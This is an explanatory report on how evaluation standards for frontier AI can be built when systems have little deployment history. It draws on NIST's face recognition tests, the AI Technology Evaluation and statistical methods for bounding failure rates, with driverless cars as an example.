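# Developing evaluation standards for AI systems with limited deployment history

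## What an evaluation standard is and what a deployment record adds

An evaluation standard is an agreed document that sets out how to test some property of a product and how to report the result. Some standards also set a level that the product must reach to pass. Evaluation standards exist for fire doors, body armour and fingerprint readers. The people who write them can usually draw on a deployment record, meaning the logs, stored images, complaints, incident reports and other records that ordinary use of the product has produced since it entered service. Records from ordinary use rather than from tests are also called operational data.

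Writers of standards for frontier AI have much less information to work with. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which carry out tasks by operating software themselves. Developers replace these models within months, add new abilities with each release, and hold most of the records. Governments and buyers still want to know before each release how the new model will behave.

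### From a measurement to a regulation

People use the word "standard" for several different things. If a fingerprint reader at a factory gate turns away 30 of 1,000 enrolled workers, that result is a measurement of one device on one occasion. The test method is the procedure that produced the result, described in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it, including how many workers to test, how many attempts each gets and whether a second try counts. A guideline gives non-binding advice on choosing and running such tests. A consensus standard may contain the same advice word for word, but interested parties have negotiated the text and a recognised body has approved it. A regulation has the force of law.

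HL7 UK, a health data standards group, attributes the formal definition of a standard to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). That definition requires both consensus and approval by a recognised body. HZN, the Croatian standards institute, gives almost the same definition and notes that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Relying on experience is awkward for frontier AI because these systems have limited deployment history. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* uses "normative document" as an umbrella term for standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations. The term excludes measurements because they don't set rules.

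A voluntary standard can easily become a regulation. According to NIST, compliance with consensus standards is voluntary unless government regulators adopt or refer to them. US law encourages this, since the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act directs federal agencies to adopt voluntary consensus standards wherever possible, according to NIST's *Documentary Standards*. A weak test can therefore become a legal requirement without anyone improving it first.

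The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was founded in 1901. Quality Digest describes it as the country's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement, and NIST's *About Us* describes it as a non-regulatory agency. It mostly produces measurements, test methods and guidelines. It also contributes to consensus standards, but NIST notes that the US groups that issue them are usually private non-profits, such as the engineers' organisation IEEE.

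This division of labour has exceptions. NIST's Office of Law Enforcement Standards developed voluntary performance standards for police equipment. According to NIST, staff tested samples in the laboratory to find the attributes that mattered, developed test methods, and set a minimum performance requirement for each essential attribute. They published technical reports and user guidelines separately.

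In AI, NIST has mostly worked on the earlier steps of that path. It began in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification, and according to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* it has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft guideline of 24 November 2026, covers experiments that compare what people achieve with and without AI help, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. A NIST consortium also prepares "zero drafts", first texts of standards that then go to committees led by the private sector, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

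### Why NIST pages now say "SI"

The "SI" in these titles stands for "super intelligence" and means AI. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to use the new term in their communications, websites and reports. The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, exempts historical documents and keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for the time being. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a workshop draft, mentions the agency's "long history of AI measurement and evaluation activities"; the current web page has the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI".

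The unit of NIST that tests frontier models has changed its name twice. NIST (2025) announced in June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* of 12 October 2026 already uses that name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the unit's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

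By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). It is uncertain how much of that work will reach the people who write standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that the centre has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. Congress had started asking in August why reports on particular systems no longer appeared. The uplift draft, which came out two weeks after the story, is a guideline on how to test and does not replace the missing results.

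### Two ways for a test to be valid

A precise, repeatable test can still be useless if it measures the wrong thing or its results don't carry over to real use.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, gives the example of a developer who claims that a model is good at mathematical reasoning. The benchmark behind the claim, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, recorded how often the model answered mathematics problems correctly. A model that had seen similar problems in training could score well with little reasoning, in which case the claim would be wrong even though the score was accurate.

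Predictive validity is the degree to which test results forecast what happens in use. Suppose a hospital tests a model that summarises patients' notes and finds errors in 2% of the summaries. Over the next six months, its doctors check the summaries they receive and find errors in 9%. The test may well have measured the right property, errors in summaries, but it failed as a forecast, perhaps because the test notes were tidier than real ones. Such a difference between the cases in a test and the cases in use is called distribution shift. Conversely, a crude quiz might correctly predict how five models will rank in usefulness, even though nobody can say what the quiz measures.

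Construct validity and predictive validity need different evidence. Experts can debate construct validity before a product has any users by examining the questions, the scoring and the ways to get a right answer for a wrong reason. Predictive validity depends on a deployment record because someone has to count outcomes after release.

NIST's staff wrote in a 2021 draft that they did not believe a single evaluation could be meaningful for all of AI, because applications, settings and properties vary. They planned to build evaluations for the uses that most needed them. This approach is manageable for a fingerprint reader, which has one use, but harder for a general-purpose chat model, because its developer cannot list the uses in advance.

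### Stored data, staged trials and real use

Biometrics, the recognition of people by fingerprint, face or similar traits, has well-developed terms for how far a test is from real life. They come from ISO/IEC 19795, a multi-part international standard. NIST's slide deck *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting* gives the purpose of such testing as understanding and predicting real-world error rates and throughput, so the stated aim is predictive validity. The standard distinguishes three types of test.

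A technology evaluation runs the software on stored data. Every product is tested on the same images, so the comparison is fair and anyone who has the data can repeat it. It doesn't measure how people behave in front of the device. Most AI benchmarks are technology evaluations. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes another, the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST introduced in July 2026 to grade models on exclusive data. Evaluators often sequester test data, meaning they never show it to developers, because a developer who has the questions can train a model on them.

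In a scenario evaluation, recruited people use the whole system in a staged setting. At a mock fingerprint gate, for example, the testers know who everybody is and can watch a volunteer press too lightly or use the wrong finger. The result therefore reflects human behaviour, but the samples are smaller and the volunteers know they are in a trial. The nearest equivalent for AI is the uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with a model's help and others without it.

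An operational evaluation measures the system in real use, where nobody controls the users, the weather or the lighting. It is the most realistic of the three, but it often lacks ground truth, the correct answer against which to score an output. Suppose the factory's log has 1,000 attempts and 30 rejections. The system rejection rate is 3%, which we can calculate without ground truth. But some of the 30 may be strangers whom the reader was right to refuse, and the log doesn't distinguish strangers who got in from workers. If a guard had checked badges and found that 10 of the 30 were strangers and that no others had got in, the reader would have wrongly refused 20 of 990 attempts by genuine workers, or about 2%. Without the guard or some other extra observation, nobody can calculate the error rate. Similarly, a developer with millions of logged conversations can easily count refusals and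 complaints, but needs an independent check to find the confident wrong answers that users believed.

Part 1 of the standard (2006 edition) also excludes people who deliberately try to defeat the system. Deliberate misuse is one of the main things evaluators of a frontier model want to know about, so they can use the standard's vocabulary but need a scope that includes misuse.

### Four jobs for a deployment record

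A deployment record supplies test cases. NIST's face recognition tests, for example, use photographs from real border crossings, which include bad lighting and turned heads that a test designer might not think of. Raw records seldom come with correct answers attached, and labelling them costs money. The 2021 draft describes one way to reduce this cost, called "active evaluation", in which evaluators run the systems on a large unlabelled collection, then choose step by step which items to have labelled, to keep both the labelling effort and the uncertainty of the result low.

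A deployment record also yields failure rates, if someone has counted the uses as well as the failures. Ten incident reports indicate a much higher failure rate after a thousand uses than after a billion. Collections of incidents often lack the number of uses.

Third, evaluators can use the record to check the test itself. If products that do well in the laboratory also do well in service, evaluators have a reason to trust the laboratory result for the next product. Testing more carefully can't make up for a poor match between laboratory and service results.

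Finally, a deployment record gives reasons to revise the test. NIST's staff observed in 2021 that organisations had deployed AI systems at some expense, often without effectively measuring crucial properties, and in several cases had abandoned or paused them when signs of trouble appeared. Such a withdrawal points to a property the test should have measured.

Not all of these jobs need a record of the product under test. Test cases can come from the activity the product serves. For example, travellers are photographed at the border whichever software compares the pictures, so last year's photographs can test a new algorithm. A failure rate has to come from the product itself, or from one so similar that the difference doesn't matter. It therefore helps to ask what is missing when a system has "limited deployment history".

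### Three meanings of "limited deployment history"

"Limited deployment history" can mean that a system has had little use in total. For example, an AI controller for a new type of reactor might have run for only a few hundred hours worldwide, leaving hardly any material for a test.

Limited deployment history can also mean that the current version has had little use. A chat service that handles 10 million conversations a day has a record of 300 million after a month. If the developer then replaces the model, the new model starts with no record of its own. The old conversations are still good evidence of what people ask. They are evidence of how the new model will answer only to the extent that the two models behave alike, which is least certain for the new abilities that were the reason for the release.

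A widely used model may also never have been used under the conditions that matter. Even hundreds of millions of conversations about recipes, homework and spreadsheets reveal little about what happens when a trained biologist sets out to misuse the model, or when a company leaves it running overnight as an agent with the passwords to its servers. For government tests, Edwards reports, developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the models are capable of. Customers get the model with its safeguards on, so records of their use cannot directly confirm or refute the results of those tests.

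A popular chat model has plenty of deployment history in total, but none for its current version and none under the rare or hostile conditions that worry governments most. It is wrong to call such a model "untested in the real world," but its hundreds of millions of conversations don't prove that the current version is safe.

Keller and colleagues at CAISI sort the open problems of AI measurement into three groups. The first concerns validity, including how to build sound benchmarks, how to detect test questions that have leaked into training data, and the question "How well do pre-deployment evaluations predict post-deployment functionality, risk, and impacts?" The second concerns interpretation, since many reports omit error bars, human baselines, or details that readers need to judge them. The third concerns measurement in the field, and they write that evaluations after deployment are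 necessary and often neglected.

Answering that requires a forecast made before release and a count of what happened in use afterwards, both for the same version and the same property. CAISI's agreements with developers allow it to test models before and after release, but testing after release doesn't provide that count. The developer holds most of the data needed for it, and may have replaced the model before the count covers enough use to be informative.

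## How NIST builds a test from operational records

Police and border agencies that use face recognition software hold photographs that the companies writing the software often never see. NIST has built a long-running series of tests on this arrangement. The series, originally called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). One track covers identification, in which a program searches a database for the face in a given photograph. Agencies use such searches to look for suspects, for example, or to catch people applying for a second passport under another name.

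### From police files to a test set

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested 203 programs from 51 companies and one university. Their main dataset contains 26.6 million portraits that US police took of 12.3 million people during routine work between 2002 and 2017. NIST added border photographs later, and has thanked two offices of the Department of Homeland Security for discussions and image data.

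The police collection also contained pictures that would have spoiled the test. NIST removed those without a face and set aside 200,000 side views and 3.2 million pictures from cheap webcams for separate, harder tests. Another 2.5 million press and amateur photographs came from the internet.

NIST then needs the ground truth, meaning which pictures show the same person. Police files provide this, because photographs from several arrests of one person should carry the same identity number. The police had already done this expensive identification work for their own purposes.

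NIST enrols an earlier photograph of a person in the database and searches with their most recent one, taken in a different calendar year. This gave 154,549 "mated" searches, in which the person is in the database. NIST also ran 331,254 "non-mated" searches with photographs of people it had left out of the database. Many academic benchmarks omit non-mated searches, which Grother and colleagues consider bad practice. A developer who knows that every search has a match can write a program that always names somebody. Such a program would be useless at a passport office where most applicants are new.

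NIST withholds the police and border photographs from developers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), a draft update with new datasets, notes that this resembles a normal sale, since developers very often have no access to their customers' pictures. The internet photographs are a partial exception because developers may have come across them, though they don't know which ones NIST chose.

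Developers send NIST a compiled program that follows a common interface, and NIST runs it on its own computers. NIST cannot see how the program works and doesn't train or adjust it. Agencies use the software in much the same way, leaving it unchanged until the next upgrade.

### Two error rates and a threshold

For each search, the program returns a list of candidates with a score for how closely each one resembles the search photograph. An agency can set a threshold and ignore every candidate that scores lower. NIST counts two types of error:

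- The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of mated searches in which the right person is missing from the top candidates or scores below the threshold.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR), or false alarm rate, is the share of non-mated searches in which at least one candidate scores at or above the threshold.

NIST counts a mated search as a miss if the program crashes or can't find a face in the picture, so a developer can't lower the miss rate by skipping hard pictures.

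Suppose a small test has ten mated searches. The program ranks the right person first every time, with scores of 98, 96, 95, 93, 91, 88, 84, 79, 66 and 52. In ten non-mated searches, the highest-scoring wrong candidates get 81, 70, 61, 55, 47, 44, 38, 33, 29 and 20. The error rates then depend on where the agency puts the threshold:

| Threshold | Misses | FNIR | False alarms | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
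| 50 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 65 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 75 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 85 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

No threshold removes both errors, because one wrong candidate (81) scores higher than three of the right ones (79, 66 and 52). A better program would separate the two sets of scores more.

The choice of threshold often depends on staffing. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and enough staff to review ten alarms an hour. Working around the clock, the staff could review 240 alarms a day, so the office might aim for an FPIR of 240 in 10,000, or 0.024, and accept the resulting miss rate.

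The miss rate with a high threshold can be far higher than the headline figure. In 2019, with 12 million people in the database and no threshold, a program from the Japanese company NEC failed to rank the right person first in 0.14% of mated searches. With the threshold high enough that one non-mated search in 1,000 raised an alarm, the best program, also from NEC, missed 7.9%. The lower figure is relevant to a detective who reviews every candidate list, and the higher one to a system that acts with little human review. A standard that asked for "accuracy" without fixing the threshold would let a vendor quote either figure.

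### What border and kiosk photographs added

Records that span many years allow tests that nobody could stage. Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with more than 10 million taken up to 18 years later. At one false alarm per 1,000 searches, an NEC program missed 0.7% of people when the photographs were at most two years apart and 2.7% when they were 14 to 18 years apart. A Microsoft program missed 2.7% and 25.9% for the same gaps. The difference between the programs would matter much less to an agency that renews its photographs every few years than to one that keeps them for decades.

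But faces in mugshots are easy to recognize, because an attendant is present and the person usually faces the camera. By 2019 the best programs made very few errors on them. Grother and colleagues did not consider frontal face recognition a solved problem, though they noted that an advocate might call it one given such low error rates. Results on the next datasets supported their view.

In December 2020 NIST added tests that use immigration photographs. The database for these tests holds 1.6 million portraits that staff took in immigration offices with proper lighting. NIST searches it with pictures from border lanes and self-service kiosks. In the border lanes, the camera is cheap, the light varies and other travellers stand in the background. The kiosk camera sits above a touch screen and takes the picture without waiting for the traveller to look up, so some heads tilt down by more than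 45 degrees. The frame also cuts off some tall people above the eyes or even at the nose.

On the kiosk pictures, Grother and colleagues found error rates that were often above 20%, even for the more accurate programs. The error rates near 0.1% on mugshots therefore depended on the attendant and the lighting as well as the software. A buyer who used the mugshot results to plan a kiosk system would have badly underestimated its error rate, and could have discovered the mistake only by testing on kiosk pictures, not by adding more mugshots.

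The harder pictures also keep the test useful for comparing new products, because they can reveal improvements that a test using only mugshots could miss. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk from the face recognition company ROC, used NIST's published results for one-to-one matching, a simpler task in which the program compares two photographs. Mugshot accuracy among the top ten programs had hardly changed in three years, while errors on the visa and border pictures had fallen by a factor of about 1.5.

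In NIST's March 2021 update, the two best programs had miss rates between 3% and 5% on 12 million mugshots, at one false alarm per 1,000 searches. NIST has updated its results many times since, but it suspended testing in 2025 to upgrade its computers and install new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N* reports that new programs had arrived by mid-February 2026, but most of the leaders were the same as at the end of 2025.

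### Where the method breaks

Operational files contain mistakes, which matter more as the products improve. For the 2019 report, NIST's staff looked at 600 pairs of photographs that one or both of the two leading programs had failed to match. About 35% of the pairs included a side view that should not have been in the set. About 30% included a picture of a tattoo of a face. About 15% clearly showed two different people under one identity number. Most of the rest were of very poor quality.

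Some records paired a person with a photograph of a tattoo or of somebody else, so no program could match them correctly. Grother and colleagues estimated that with one recent photograph enrolled per person, these two faults alone would give a perfect program a miss rate of about 0.18%. One of Microsoft's programs scored 0.18%. With 154,549 searches and an observed miss rate of 0.2%, the researchers could be 99% confident that the true rate was no higher than 0.228%, a margin of 0.028 percentage points for random error. The estimated miss rate from faulty records was more than six times that margin, and a larger sample from the same files would not have reduced it.

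NIST removed many of the wrongly included pictures in March 2020, and miss rates fell for every program. The clean-up also reversed a 2019 finding that enrolling all of a person's earlier photographs produced up to half as many misses as enrolling only the latest one. Afterwards, enrolling only the latest photograph worked better. The 2019 result presumably arose because one bad picture affected a program less when it had several photographs to work from. An agency that had designed its database around that result would have based the design on an artefact of how the photographs were filed.

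False alarms were harder to correct. Staff collected 1,839 of the highest-scoring pairs of supposedly different people and found it very difficult to tell whether a pair showed twins, lookalikes or one person with two identity numbers. They removed only 57 plainly faulty pairs, including six in which the program had matched Bob Marley's or Che Guevara's face on a T-shirt. An evaluator may be unable to determine the right answer even when a task has only one.

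NIST found these faults by examining the failures of the best programs. This takes little work, and evaluators can do the same with any test that has an answer key. When a strong AI model fails a question it ought to get right, they should check the key.

The people in the photographs were under arrest, applying for an immigration benefit or crossing a border, and did not volunteer for a software test. NIST's Research Protections Office decided that the project was not human subjects research under federal rules. The mugshots that NIST prints as examples come from a separate collection of people who have died. The office's decision would be a weak precedent for using chat logs, which can contain medical histories and family quarrels as well as a face.

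Stored pictures leave out much of what happens at a gate. NIST excludes live border gates and the accuracy of human reviewers from this evaluation, although detectives always review the candidates and reviewers make mistakes. A kiosk that told travellers to look up might avoid many errors, but a test on old kiosk pictures can't measure that. NIST has also simulated boarding for international flights, and several programs reached 99.5% accuracy or better from a single scan. The simulation also used stored photographs, so the result doesn't count passengers who walk past the camera.

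### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST began to apply the same method to AI models more generally in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST's road map (2026), "data providers" supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and in return they learn how well leading models do on their data. "Model providers" submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same tasks. Participation is voluntary.

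NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three first tasks:

- In quantum dot control, the model looks at part of a measurement from a tiny semiconductor device and gives the probabilities that it shows two dots, one dot or none. The test has 641 trials.
- In human genome variant curation, the model gets an image of a small region of a genome and a description of the variants that software has found there, and decides whether all of them are right. The test has 10,000 trials.
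- In public safety event recognition, the model sees three frames from a video and decides whether they give evidence of an emergency. The test has 3,000 trials.

The evaluation period opened in August 2026. In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025, and the press does not seem to have reported any later results. On the genome task, the model had an average error rate of 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.549 to 0.572. If this is the plain mean of the two error rates, as the name suggests, the model did worse than a program that always gave the same answer, which would score 0.5. On the public safety task, its score was 0.069, where lower is better, but the interval ran from 0.031 to 0.104, so even 3,000 trials left a lot of uncertainty.

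NIST plans four phases and gives no dates for them. In the first, it will accept very few outside tests and models while it works out how to handle them. It wants to add more types of task in the second, add large numbers of tests and models in the third, and keep growing as needs change in the fourth. It eventually wants hundreds of tests and enough security to hold controlled unclassified information, which is government data that is not secret but that agencies may not release freely. The road map specifically mentions operational data. An agency could then test models on its own case files without publishing them, much as the police photographs have been used to test face recognition.

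NIST says it will publish each eligible model's scores and their uncertainty under the model's name. CAISI has moved away from publishing because Trump administration officials asked it in June 2026 to stop issuing public reports while they carried out an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### Would the method work for frontier AI?

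The face recognition tests worked under favourable conditions. The task was narrow, each search had one right answer, the cases stayed much the same from year to year, and agencies were willing to share their records. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

A face search is always the same job, so NIST could write one interface and use the same two error rates for every product. Frontier models have no such single job, so AITE tests them on narrow tasks. This works well for a buyer whose own job resembles one of the tasks, but the results are less informative about the model as a whole. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add, so the tasks will not be a representative sample of what people do with AI. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, though it adds that many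 more datasets might allow some generalisation in some circumstances.

Some work for frontier models, such as a calculation or a computer program that must pass certain tests, has a right answer that an evaluator can check. Questions about dangerous knowledge are harder to grade. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which the company Scale AI developed with NIST's unit. Experts chose the questions, and Scale does not share them with developers. About 30 frontier models got roughly half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. But the models often differed from the experts on how serious a question's dual-use risk was, and they mostly answered even when they had flagged the risk. Evaluators can check the chemistry against an answer key, but whether the model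 should have answered depends on how one weighs the benefit against the danger, and reasonable experts may disagree about that.

Reusing existing records helps evaluators keep up when developers replace models quickly. NEC's June 2018 program failed to rank the right person first in 3.20% of searches, and its October 2018 program in 0.31%. NIST could measure this tenfold improvement after four months with photographs it already had. Chat logs are harder to reuse because a user's second message responds to the model's first reply, and a different reply might have prompted a different message. An agent also changes the files and accounts it works on, and each later step starts from those changes. People also bring new tasks to models as they improve, whereas the task of matching travellers' faces stays the same when the software improves.

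The largest difference between NIST's tests and tests of frontier AI is who holds the records. Police and border agencies could give NIST photographs that developers had never seen, and they had an obvious interest in knowing which product to buy. Grother and colleagues mention one possible exception, a cloud service to which the customer uploads its pictures. Frontier AI normally works this way, so the developer holds the records. The developer may also have trained on them, in which case they can't serve as unseen test questions even if the developer shares them.

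Sequestration is harder for the same reason. A face recognition company gives its program to NIST, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every test question. The evaluator has to trust the developer not to save the questions. Edwards reports that CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential.

Customers are a more promising source of records. A benefits office that uses a frontier model to sort claims has its own files, knows the outcomes of many of those claims, and has good reason to want a better model. AITE could test new models on those files once it can protect them, though the results would cover only the sorting of claims at that office.

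## How much failure-free operation a reliability claim needs

Suppose a benefits office gives a model 10,000 claims to sort, and staff who check every one find no mistakes. The model may still make mistakes, since one that fails on 1 claim in 50,000 would probably sort 10,000 without an error. The office can use the result to calculate the highest plausible failure rate, but not to prove that the model never fails.

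### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one use. If the uses are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely such a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

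For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Uses without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 1 in 34 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | about 1 in 3,340 |
| 1 million | 0.00030% | about 1 in 334,000 |

The office can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than about 3 claims in 10,000. This means that a model with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that the statement has a 95% probability of being true. Showing that the failure rate is below a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many uses without a failure. A single failure in n uses raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

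The formula assumes that the uses are independent. If the 10,000 claims were really 100 claims with small variations, the office would have learned little more than from 100. Failures may also cluster, for example when one badly scanned batch causes a run of mistakes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by adding a second unknown, the probability that a use fails when the one before it failed. If that probability is 90%, failures arrive in runs of about ten, and a failure-free record supports a limit no lower than about 30/n.

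The system and the conditions must also stay the same, because p may change if the model is updated or the office starts sending it a new type of claim.

Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. Suppose the office relies on complaints instead of checking the results, and only one wrong decision in ten leads to a complaint. Then 10,000 claims without a complaint support an upper limit of about 30 wrong decisions in 10,000.

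### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem decades ago when computers began to control critical functions in aircraft and nuclear plants. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

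In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) worked out what it would take to test whether a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average, or more than 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

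Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate can still require impractically long testing, because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first. Those that remain take longer to find, and fixing them helps less. Butler and Finelli tried this method with published data on six programs. For one of them, the failure rate would reach the required level only after engineers had removed 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

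Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote, but the versions can fail on the same inputs. If each version failed on one input in a million, a rate that testing can verify, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. When researchers gave 27 versions of one program a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. A developer who puts a filter behind a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has the same problem. Multiplying the two failure rates could give a misleadingly low figure, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may well get past the filter.

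Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives an input only once a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can compress many years of service into about 16 months of testing. Much AI testing resembles this, because a developer can run thousands of prompts in parallel. But someone still has to check whether each answer is right, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

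Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure. The observer should then give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. On this basis, the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program a 50% chance of running for a billion more.

The limit on how much reliability testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing somebody is willing to pay for, and faster computers have moved it. Some later writers took these papers to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, a reading that Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. As simulated tests become cheap, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the marking program is correct.

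### Adding a modest prior belief

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing begins. Bayesian statistics lets them express that knowledge as a probability distribution over possible failure rates and update it with the test results. But few people can specify a full distribution that reflects only what they know. A distribution chosen for convenience may include assumptions they didn't intend, and when the test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can affect the result more than the test data do.

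Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior belief. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) start from a statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

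For example, suppose the office wants 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1 claim in 10,000. The zero-failure bound requires about 30,000 clean uses. Now suppose the assessors can justify the 80% belief above. In the least favourable distribution, the 80% sits at exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst rate that the belief allows. The remaining 20% sits just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad model is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the rate it refers to and p the rate in the claim, the confidence after n clean uses is at least:

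θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

A model with the better failure rate has an 84% chance of completing 17,300 uses without a failure, and one with the worse rate has about an 18% chance. Weighting these by the prior belief gives 0.8 × 0.841 = 0.673 and 0.2 × 0.177 = 0.035. The first number is 95% of the total, so after a clean record the probability that the model has the better rate is 95%, and the office can make its claim with a little over half the testing.

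The saving depends heavily on the prior belief. At 90% prior confidence, the office needs about 8,300 failure-free uses. At 50%, it needs about 32,700, which is more than the zero-failure bound requires with no prior belief. This comparison is rough because the two methods define confidence differently. Exaggerating the prior allows a shorter test but makes the conclusion worthless, though a regulator can at least see the prior and ask for the reasons behind it.

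Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence in a driverless car could come from simulation, or from checking a simple safety subsystem that stops the car when something goes wrong. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional means, but not the machine learning that drives the car. Frontier models rarely have an equivalent, since a subsystem that recognises a wrong answer to any question would have to be about as capable as the model itself.

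A developer's track record is another possible source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. Starting from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's last eight models all met the target, the probability that the ninth will meet it is 90%. But this treats each release as another draw from the same population, which Littlewood and Strigini think is probably optimistic. The developer would also need good evidence that each of the eight really had met the target.

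### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Driverless cars are a useful test of these methods because they have a long public record. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure bound to them. Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

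That is the easiest case because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars do have fatal crashes and are really 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that they are safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the zero-failure calculation. Waymo's 2026 analysis finds 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It gives no separate result for deaths. The company says it has not driven far enough for that result to be statistically significant.

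The difference comes from the number of events. The table applies Waymo's published rates, and for deaths Kalra and Paddock's national rate, to 271.3 million miles:

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Deaths | about 3 | not given separately |

Chance can't plausibly explain 180 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,020. Even with only three serious crashes, the true average could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, far below the 58 expected of human drivers. For deaths, the expected number is so small that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 5% chance of having none. If Waymo's cars also cut deaths by 80%, the company would need roughly 580 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that they cause fewer deaths than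 human drivers.

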